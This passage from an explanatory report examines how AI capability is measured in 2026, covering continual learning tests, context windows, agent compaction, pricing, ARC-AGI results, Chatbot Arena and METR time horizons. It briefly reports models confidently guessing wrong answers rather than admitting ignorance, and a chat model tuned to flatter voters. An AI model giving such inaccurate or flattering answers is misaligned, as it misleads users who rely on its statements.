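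*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments. In one, an engineer's team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next.

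The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). These figures depend on how hard the assignments are as well as on how well the agent learns. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every criterion, with an average of about 27 per assignment, and a failure on the first assignment counts as a failure on all five. Feedback on a failed attempt, plus one chance to revise, raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. This gain from a second try is weak evidence of what an agent would gain from months of practice.

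Tests of stored lessons have produced more encouraging results. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts one to three short lessons from each of an agent's past attempts and merges them into guidelines. With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate was 9.5 points higher on AppWorld, a benchmark of work across several apps. The best number of guidelines depended on the model, and a strong model kept improving as the list grew. The lessons address recurring mistakes that notes can fix, such as misreading a list that runs over several pages.

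*Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights could learn from the feedback their ordinary work produced. The stored experience also helped when a different model used it, so a company could pass the lessons to a new model. In both studies, the knowledge is in files, and the window only has to hold the part needed for the current job.

These tests are evidence against the strong form of Patel's 2025 complaint, that users are stuck with the abilities a model has on its first day. But none of them follows an agent through anything like six months of one job, and they don't show the steady growth in judgment that Patel saw in human editors.

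### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that labs would release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Some people expected automated AI researchers to solve the problem sooner. Patel called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could do that.

By November 2026 Patel no longer thought so. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this on AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He thinks much of AI research is similar, because a lab can measure whether a change makes a model better.

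This reasoning does not involve longer windows. Patel still thinks the missing ability to learn on the job matters, but he now expects automated research to supply it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, had argued for this route in a comment on the June 2025 essay. In that comment, he gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028.

Lambert's view moved in the opposite direction, or at least stayed the same while the debate shifted. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature.

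Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas had predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". Amodei guessed that AI would be able to do that job in one to three years, which means between February 2027 and February 2029.

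## One-million-token models in 2026: similar windows, different abilities

By late 2026 nearly all the leading models had context windows of about a million tokens. Their performance still differed noticeably, and progress did not slow once windows stopped growing, so window size is a poor proxy for general ability.

### Progress without longer windows

Google's *Long context* records that Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a window of two million tokens in 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has about half that. According to AI Toolbox, all of Google's current models also have windows of about a million tokens, and it advises customers to choose between them on reasoning, speed and cost.

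Over the same period, AI agents improved sharply at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures this with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good, with no credit for half-finished projects.

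The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index comes closer than most tests to testing the "generalise" step because its projects differ so much.

Some leading models did get longer windows during those thirteen months. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Opus 4.6 was the first Claude Opus model with a million tokens, five times as many as Opus 4.5. So longer windows could explain part of the rise since 2025. They can't explain the differences between these four models, all from the second half of 2026:

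| Model | Window (tokens) | Remote Labor Index | Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 20.8% | 42.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 74.6% |

Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1. It had the same size context window and cost a fifth less per token, but it scored more than twice as high on the freelance projects. Anthropic describes the newer model as better at testing its own work, questioning conclusions it has inherited and coordinating other agents.

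Even Fable 5.2 falls short of a professional on most of the freelance projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Eight models compared

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. The October 2026 version weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Among other things, a model has to make changes to open-source software that the project's maintainer would accept, solve research-level physics problems, and avoid guessing when it does not know a fact. The new version is harder than the last, so GPT-6 Astra's drop from 61.2 in September to 57 does not mean the model got worse.

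The index doesn't mainly reward long windows, so the comparison isn't circular. The October version dropped Artificial Analysis's long-context reasoning test. In the largest knowledge-work test, the agent has thousands of files, far too many to read at once, and opens the ones it needs by running code. Another test, GDP.pdf, does put whole documents into the window, but its 100 tasks average 46 pages each, or roughly 15,000 to 31,000 tokens of text, and it counts for 5% of the score.

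In the table below, the window sizes for the Claude and GPT models come from their developers. The other window sizes and the scores come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, except Fable 5.2's score, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Each score is the model's best across its settings.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 65 |
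| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,000,000 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 500,000 | 35 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000,000 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 256,000 | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer | 131,000 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1,000,000 | 6 |

Fable 5.2's score is from November and the others are from October, but this makes little difference. By 17 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had gained one point, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released that day, scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra with the same window size.

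Models with a million-token window score from 6 to 65. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning ties with Muse Glimmer, whose window is less than a seventh as long, and Grok 4.7 beats Mistral Large 4 despite having half the window. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 Argon both take a million tokens, but Flash-Lite scores 12 and Argon scores 50. They cost $0.30 and $2.00 per million input tokens, respectively.

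A single model can also cover much of that range, depending on the effort setting the customer chooses, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, with the same weights and window. Maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task.

Window size is still some evidence of ability. The October leaderboard lists 83 combinations of model and effort setting. The 71 with windows of about a million tokens average 35 points, and the 12 with smaller windows average 17. But several of those 12 use small, cheap models such as Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scores 2, and would do badly on research physics with any window.

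The longest advertised windows belong to models outside the top of the market. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025 with a ten-million-token window, first for window size and Fable 5.2 first for intelligence. Scout has no score on the current intelligence index, and its measured effective length was very short. In July 2026 the South African start-up Refiant launched its Protea models, also with ten million tokens. *SA's Refiant debuts long-context AI models* (Gibson, 2026) called this one of the largest windows ever available to the public. Another start-up, Subquadratic, released Savant in December, aiming for efficient reasoning over very long inputs, according to *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026). ("Subquadratic" means that computation grows more slowly than the square of the input's length, so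 doubling the length less than quadruples the computation.) A very long window is one of the few ways left for a small company to stand out when it can't match the leaders on general ability.

### How agents work past the window

A long job can involve far more text than a million-token window holds. An agent that spends a day repairing software might go through 5 million tokens of instructions, code, test results and its own reasoning. Agents get around the limit in three main ways.

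Compaction replaces old material in the context window with a summary. Claude Code does this when a user types "/compact", and Anthropic also built it into Opus 4.6 for long-running tasks. Suppose an agent repairing software processes 5 million tokens in a day, and each summary is 20,000 tokens long. If compaction happens whenever the window reaches 900,000 tokens, the day's work needs five compactions. With a 200,000-token window compacted at 180,000, it needs 31. Each compaction discards detail, and later summaries are partly summaries of earlier ones. In this example the longer window doesn't make the agent any better at repairing software, but it gives the agent fewer chances to lose the record of why it made a change.

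An agent can also keep notes in files. A summary always takes up room in the window, while a note takes up room only when the agent opens it. The agent might record that a test fails at random and can be ignored, then look this up when the test fails again three days later. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. With a million-token window, the model can do this only if most of the material is outside the window at any moment.

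A lead agent can also split a job into parts and give each part to a sub-agent, usually another copy of the same model or a cheaper one, with its own window. The sub-agent reads what it needs and sends back a short report. If 100 sub-agents each read 900,000 tokens and report in 1,000, they read 90 million tokens in total, but the lead agent receives only 100,000. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a test version of a similar feature from OpenAI.

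Sub-agents work best when the parts of a job are independent, such as checking 500 files for the same mistake. They can fail on jobs like the supply contract from the first section, where the penalty was on page 212, the cap on page 388, and the amendment that raised the cap on page 655. If the lead agent gives each third of the contract to a different sub-agent, none of them reads all three clauses. The lead agent gets the right answer only if each report mentions its clause, and the sub-agent reading page 655 may not have been told that late deliveries are the issue. A single model that reads all 700 pages well avoids this problem.

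So the window still limits how much material an agent can consider at once, but it no longer limits how much the agent can work through in total. The software around the model selects what goes into the window, so two products built on the same model can perform quite differently on the same long job.

### What a long input costs

Processing a long input takes more computation and more memory, and prices have reflected this. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for requests with up to 272,000 input tokens. Above that, it doubles the input price and raises the output price by half, for the whole request and not only for the excess. Anthropic used to charge extra for long inputs as well, but dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 13 March 2026, according to AI Central's *The million token models*. This is what the input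 alone costs in each case:

| Input (tokens) | GPT-6 Astra, with surcharge | Claude Opus 4.6, flat rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 272,000 | $2.72 | $1.36 |
| 273,000 | $5.46 | $1.37 |
| 922,000 | $18.44 | $4.61 |

Amazon lists GPT-6 Astra on its cloud service with two context windows, one of 272,000 tokens and the advertised one of 1,050,000, each with its own prices. Adding 1,000 tokens to a 272,000-token request puts it in the larger window and doubles its price.

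Other models also have price thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro's input price doubled above 200,000 tokens, from $2 to $4 per million. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than its predecessor, at $8 per million input tokens, but keeps the surcharge above 272,000. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 has no surcharge, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a page on the AI model tracker TensorFeed.

AI Central interprets a flat rate as a sign that the developer trusts its model with a full window, and a surcharge as a hedge. That is plausible for early 2026, but it doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI kept the surcharge even though the model scores 96.3% on its retrieval test at more than half a million tokens. The simpler explanation is that long requests cost OpenAI more to serve and it prefers to charge the customers who send them. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to process long inputs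 or may be spreading the cost over all its customers, and we can't tell which from its prices.

Long inputs add to an agent's cost at every step, because the model has to take in the whole context each time. Developers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the processed input and charging less to reuse it. GPT-6 Astra's rate for cached input is $1 per million tokens, or $2 above the threshold. Rereading 900,000 tokens therefore costs $1.80 a step, or $180 over 100 steps. If the agent compacts its context to 200,000 tokens, rereading costs $0.20 a step, or $20 in total, which is one-ninth as much for a context 4.5 times shorter.

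Long inputs are also slow. According to AI Central, a model given a full window takes more than two minutes to produce the first word of its answer, which is fine for an overnight job but not for a conversation. Because of the price and the delay, even users whose model handles a million tokens perfectly have good reason to send fewer.

### Whether high ability needs a long window

A long window could still be necessary for high ability, even if it isn't sufficient. Every combination on the October leaderboard that scores 36 or more has a window of about a million tokens, and the best with a smaller window, Grok 4.7, scores 35. If half a million tokens were enough, one might expect at least one leading developer to have stopped there to save money.

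But the companies that can afford to train the strongest models can also afford to offer long windows, and customers now expect them. That would produce the same pattern even if the extra tokens added nothing to the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a recent counterexample, since it was one of the strongest models of late 2025 and had a 200,000-token window.

The argument that a large context window is necessary is stronger for long jobs than for general ability. With a larger window, an agent compacts its history less often and so loses fewer details. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents that kept their full history did at least as well as those that relied on notes or extracted memories. A larger window should help an agent that works on one codebase for days, but not someone asking a hard physics question that fits on a page.

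The length of input that models can use well also kept growing while the advertised window size stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's scores on the longest inputs of its retrieval test rose sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This may explain some of the progress on the Remote Labor Index, since a freelance project can involve many files and hours of work. If so, better use of the same window size contributed to what agents can do in 2026.

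## Benchmark scores as headlines: the ARC-AGI tests and Chatbot Arena

A benchmark score is usually better evidence of general intelligence than a parameter count or a context window size, because a model has to do something to earn it. But a score also depends on how the developer prepared for the test, which version of the model took it and what software ran it, and headlines rarely mention any of these. The ARC-AGI tests are worth examining because their designer was trying to measure general intelligence and had thought hard about how such measurements go wrong.

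### Puzzles meant to measure learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the field's habit of judging progress by skill at games. His main example was chess. In the 1970s the AI pioneer Allen Newell and others thought a machine would need planning, search and several kinds of learning to master the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the knowledge that went into it turned out to be useful only for similar board games. A machine can play chess well without the general abilities that people need for it.

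A developer can also raise a system's skill at a task through extensive practice. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, amateurs had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to pick out the shape that appears most often. In another, the solver extends a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off.

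The ARC-AGI puzzles need only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, so general knowledge doesn't help. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret.

Chollet hoped that a machine with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, and said his hope might fail as Newell's hopes for chess had. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including "Test validity is not established", meaning that nobody had checked whether a person or machine that did well on ARC would do well at anything else.

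### o3 and the 87.5%

For five years language models did badly on the test. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. That December OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had co-founded to run the tests, try a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two scores on hidden puzzles:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
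|---|---|---|---|
| Within ARC Prize's budget | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| About 172 times the computation | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" because o3 was adapting to puzzles it had not seen, but he wrote in the same post that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI". He noted that o3 still failed some puzzles that people found very easy, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test. By his criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

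*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how o3 achieved its score. It argues that ARC puzzles are unusual because a solver can try huge numbers of combinations of simple operations and check them against the examples. Most problems outside the test, such as surgery, don't allow this.

Two further facts weaken the 87.5% score as evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The preview also differed from the o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released model scored 53% on the same test at its medium setting.

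### From 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%, far below even Chollet's forecast. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

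Part of this rise probably came from the kind of practice Chollet had tried to prevent. He had avoided puzzles that a program could generate in bulk, but by 2025 a developer could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it believes this happened with both of the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are ARC's colour codes, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

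Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models that solve an ARC puzzle have grasped its rule. They took 400 puzzles from the first ARC test and asked five strong models to use each rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

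The three best models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but models passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Some drop is expected, because a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. But models frequently contradicted rules they had written down correctly, which the scoring does not easily explain. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made by hand, the models passed all five tests between 1% and 8% of the time.

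The scores were still informative. Chatbots that answered without reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1 however large they became, and scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, before those models made coding agents into successful products. This is some of the validity evidence Chollet lacked in 2019. It shows that a jump in scores can accompany a real change in what models do, but not that a model scoring 95% has 95% of a person's general ability.

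### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to discover them by pressing keys and clicking on cells, then use what it has learned in later, harder levels. Semafor presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would warn of AGI's arrival.

The score rewards economy. If a strong but typical human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is:

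level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model finishes each of the first four levels in 20 actions but doesn't finish the fifth. It earns 25% on each finished level, and those four levels carry 10/15 of the weight, so it scores about 17%.

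At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, while ARC Prize reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. The two figures are on different scales, because the 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from official records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize at first planned to publish official scores without any special software, or harness, around the model, because a harness can contain human knowledge about particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the games, and that knowledge raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. Its score on another game stayed at 0%.

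But every test needs some software, and even the plain version strongly affected the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped settle open problems in mathematics, did so badly, and identified two causes. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. And once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

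ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one standard method, without any company's own settings, so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reported. By September it had decided to publish both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on hidden games for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
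| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates how much the harness contributed to the higher score. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier thinking, as OpenAI's products do. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages in July and scored only 38.3%, on games easier than the hidden ones, so most of the climb to 99.9% must come from the newer model.

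The lower score also measures a skill that an agent working for weeks would need, because on the standard setup a model has to decide what to write down for itself. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions.

The choice of setup can change which company is ahead. According to figures collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, nearly nine points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's main results page, Fable has 97.72% and Astra has 100%. Each model had the same window size for both scores, but the software kept different material in the window.

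The software built around a weaker model can also raise its score substantially. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for the 2026 ARC Prize competition that reached 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with a downloadable Chinese model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saved the confirmed rules in files, which they could consult after the context window filled up. Frieder credits many small engineering choices, including training the model further on its own attempts. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

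### What a saturated test shows

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

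On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that the results contradicted its expectation that even successful models would need far more exploration than people. It called Astra a step change in ability but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the world is more complicated and open-ended.

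Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive but expected trouble with open-ended tasks. The model that scored 99.9% on the games was already having trouble with such tasks, matching human freelancers on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

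Even two tests in the same series can give different pictures of one model. These are some of ARC Prize's results:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Some of the spread in the last column arises because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted one. Still, the other column would have badly surprised anyone who in July had read 92.5% as near-human learning ability.

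GPT-6.2 Astra also has a weakness that the ARC tests don't measure. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions by Artificial Analysis, records whether a model admits when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort, Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon, whose ARC scores are within two points of Astra's, the figure was 11%. Every ARC puzzle has an answer, and saying "I don't know" earns no credit, so a model can score 100% without learning when to decline to answer.

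### The leaderboard entry nobody could download

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, has no fixed questions at all. A visitor types anything, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess does. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

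A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the votes between them, and a lead of 20 points means 53%.

On 5 April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick was rated 1417 on the Arena, putting it second. Small print in the announcement said that Meta had optimised this version for "conversationality". Users soon noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, unlike the Maverick that people could download. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to review. Its operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and they changed their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

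As with o3, the famous score belonged to a model that customers could not use. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that some companies could also test many private versions on the Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment, extra Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style questions.

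The Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not try. It also argued that picking the best of several versions gives little lasting advantage, because the published model keeps collecting new votes.

That last argument holds for luck but not for style. Suppose a company submits 27 identical models and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The luckiest will be rated about 20 points too high on average, and new votes will gradually remove the excess. If the models instead differ, and voters prefer one because it flatters them or uses more elaborate formatting, its lead will survive any number of votes. That lead may not reflect greater ability, because voters seldom check facts and many of them ask questions that any good model can answer.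 The Arena had already acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, when it added a ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

### The museum of everything

Chatbot Arena looks like a test of general ability because users can ask the models anything. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had already criticised this kind of reasoning in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly sorted objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

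Raji and colleagues argued that progress on benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising pictures, and GLUE, for understanding language, had been treated as progress in vision or language as a whole, even though researchers had built these benchmarks from whatever tasks were convenient. Any set of questions is finite and reflects the people who chose it. Raji and colleagues recommended using each benchmark only for the purpose it suits, and adding other methods, such as studying a system's errors, to find out what it can do.

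Four years later, Bean and colleagues' review suggested that little had improved. Chollet's 2019 paper was unusually honest by comparison. It admitted that evidence of validity was missing and proposed getting it by comparing success on the test with success on a range of real tasks. Raji's concern was that a test of everything may measure nothing in particular, but Chollet's test may have the opposite problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that ARC may define intelligence so narrowly that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

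### Indexes and time horizons

One response is to combine many tests, as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index does. The index is harder to game than any one of its tests, and a fluke on one test moves it only slightly. But an average doesn't show how a model's scores vary between areas. With four equally weighted areas, a model scoring 90 in coding and 30 in the other three gets 45, the same as a model scoring 45 in everything. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index in the same month it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer. The index's weights are also a matter of opinion.

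Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids picking weights by hand. It borrows a method from school examinations, in which each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness s, each model has a single ability C, and the expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published scores. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The method assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, but Epoch AI's own analysis found that it isn't quite enough. A general factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The next largest pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision, many of them Claude models, from those with the opposite strengths.

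METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a number that is easier to picture, called a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

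METR's method resembles the one behind effective context length. It fits a curve of success against task length and reports the length at which success falls to 50%, so the choice of threshold matters just as much. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only about 25 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, GPT-5 would finish an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time. People who hear "two hours" may think they can safely leave the model to work alone for that long, but it would fail about half of two-hour tasks.

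The estimates also become less precise as models improve, because few of the test tasks are long enough to be hard for them. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, unlike the work of Dwarkesh Patel's video editor.

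Time horizons are still the most informative of these headline numbers. The unit is meaningful outside the test, METR publishes the uncertainty with the estimate, and a longer horizon directly shows that a model can finish larger tasks of a certain kind. To treat time horizons as a measure of general intelligence, someone would have to show that models' horizons in law, nursing or film editing grow in step with their horizons in software.

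## Why window size was the number that got quoted: what the cases share

Nearly all the numbers developers advertised were accurate, but the claims attached to them went beyond the evidence available on launch day. This table compares seven cases, using the four steps from "the model takes N tokens" to "the model is generally intelligent".

| Headline number | Claim attached to it | Steps with evidence at launch | What later tests found |
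|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 trillion parameters (Wu Dao 2.0, 2021) | Big models are the way to AGI | None directly, though larger models had lower loss | Chinchilla, with 70 billion, beat Gopher, with 280 billion |
| 200,000 tokens (Claude 2.1, 2023) | It can work with an entire codebase | Accept | 27% or 98% on the needle test, depending on one sentence in the prompt |
| 1 million tokens (Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024) | It learns a language about as well as a person with the same book | Accept, find, part of use | Gemini 1.5 Flash translated into Kalamang better with 850 selected words than with the whole book |
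| 10 million tokens (Llama 4 Scout, 2025) | It can reason over vast codebases | Accept, find | Effective length of 464 tokens at 80% accuracy |
| 1 million tokens (Claude Fable 5 and its rivals, 2026) | It stays focused across millions of tokens | Accept, find; separate tests covered the rest | Models with this window score from 6 to 65 on one intelligence index |
| 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (o3 preview, 2024) | It adapts to tasks it has not seen | Generalise, for one kind of puzzle | The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort, and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
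| 1417 on Chatbot Arena (Llama 4 Maverick, 2025) | It is the second-best chatbot | None directly; votes showed what people liked | The downloadable version ranked around 32nd |

### What stood behind each number

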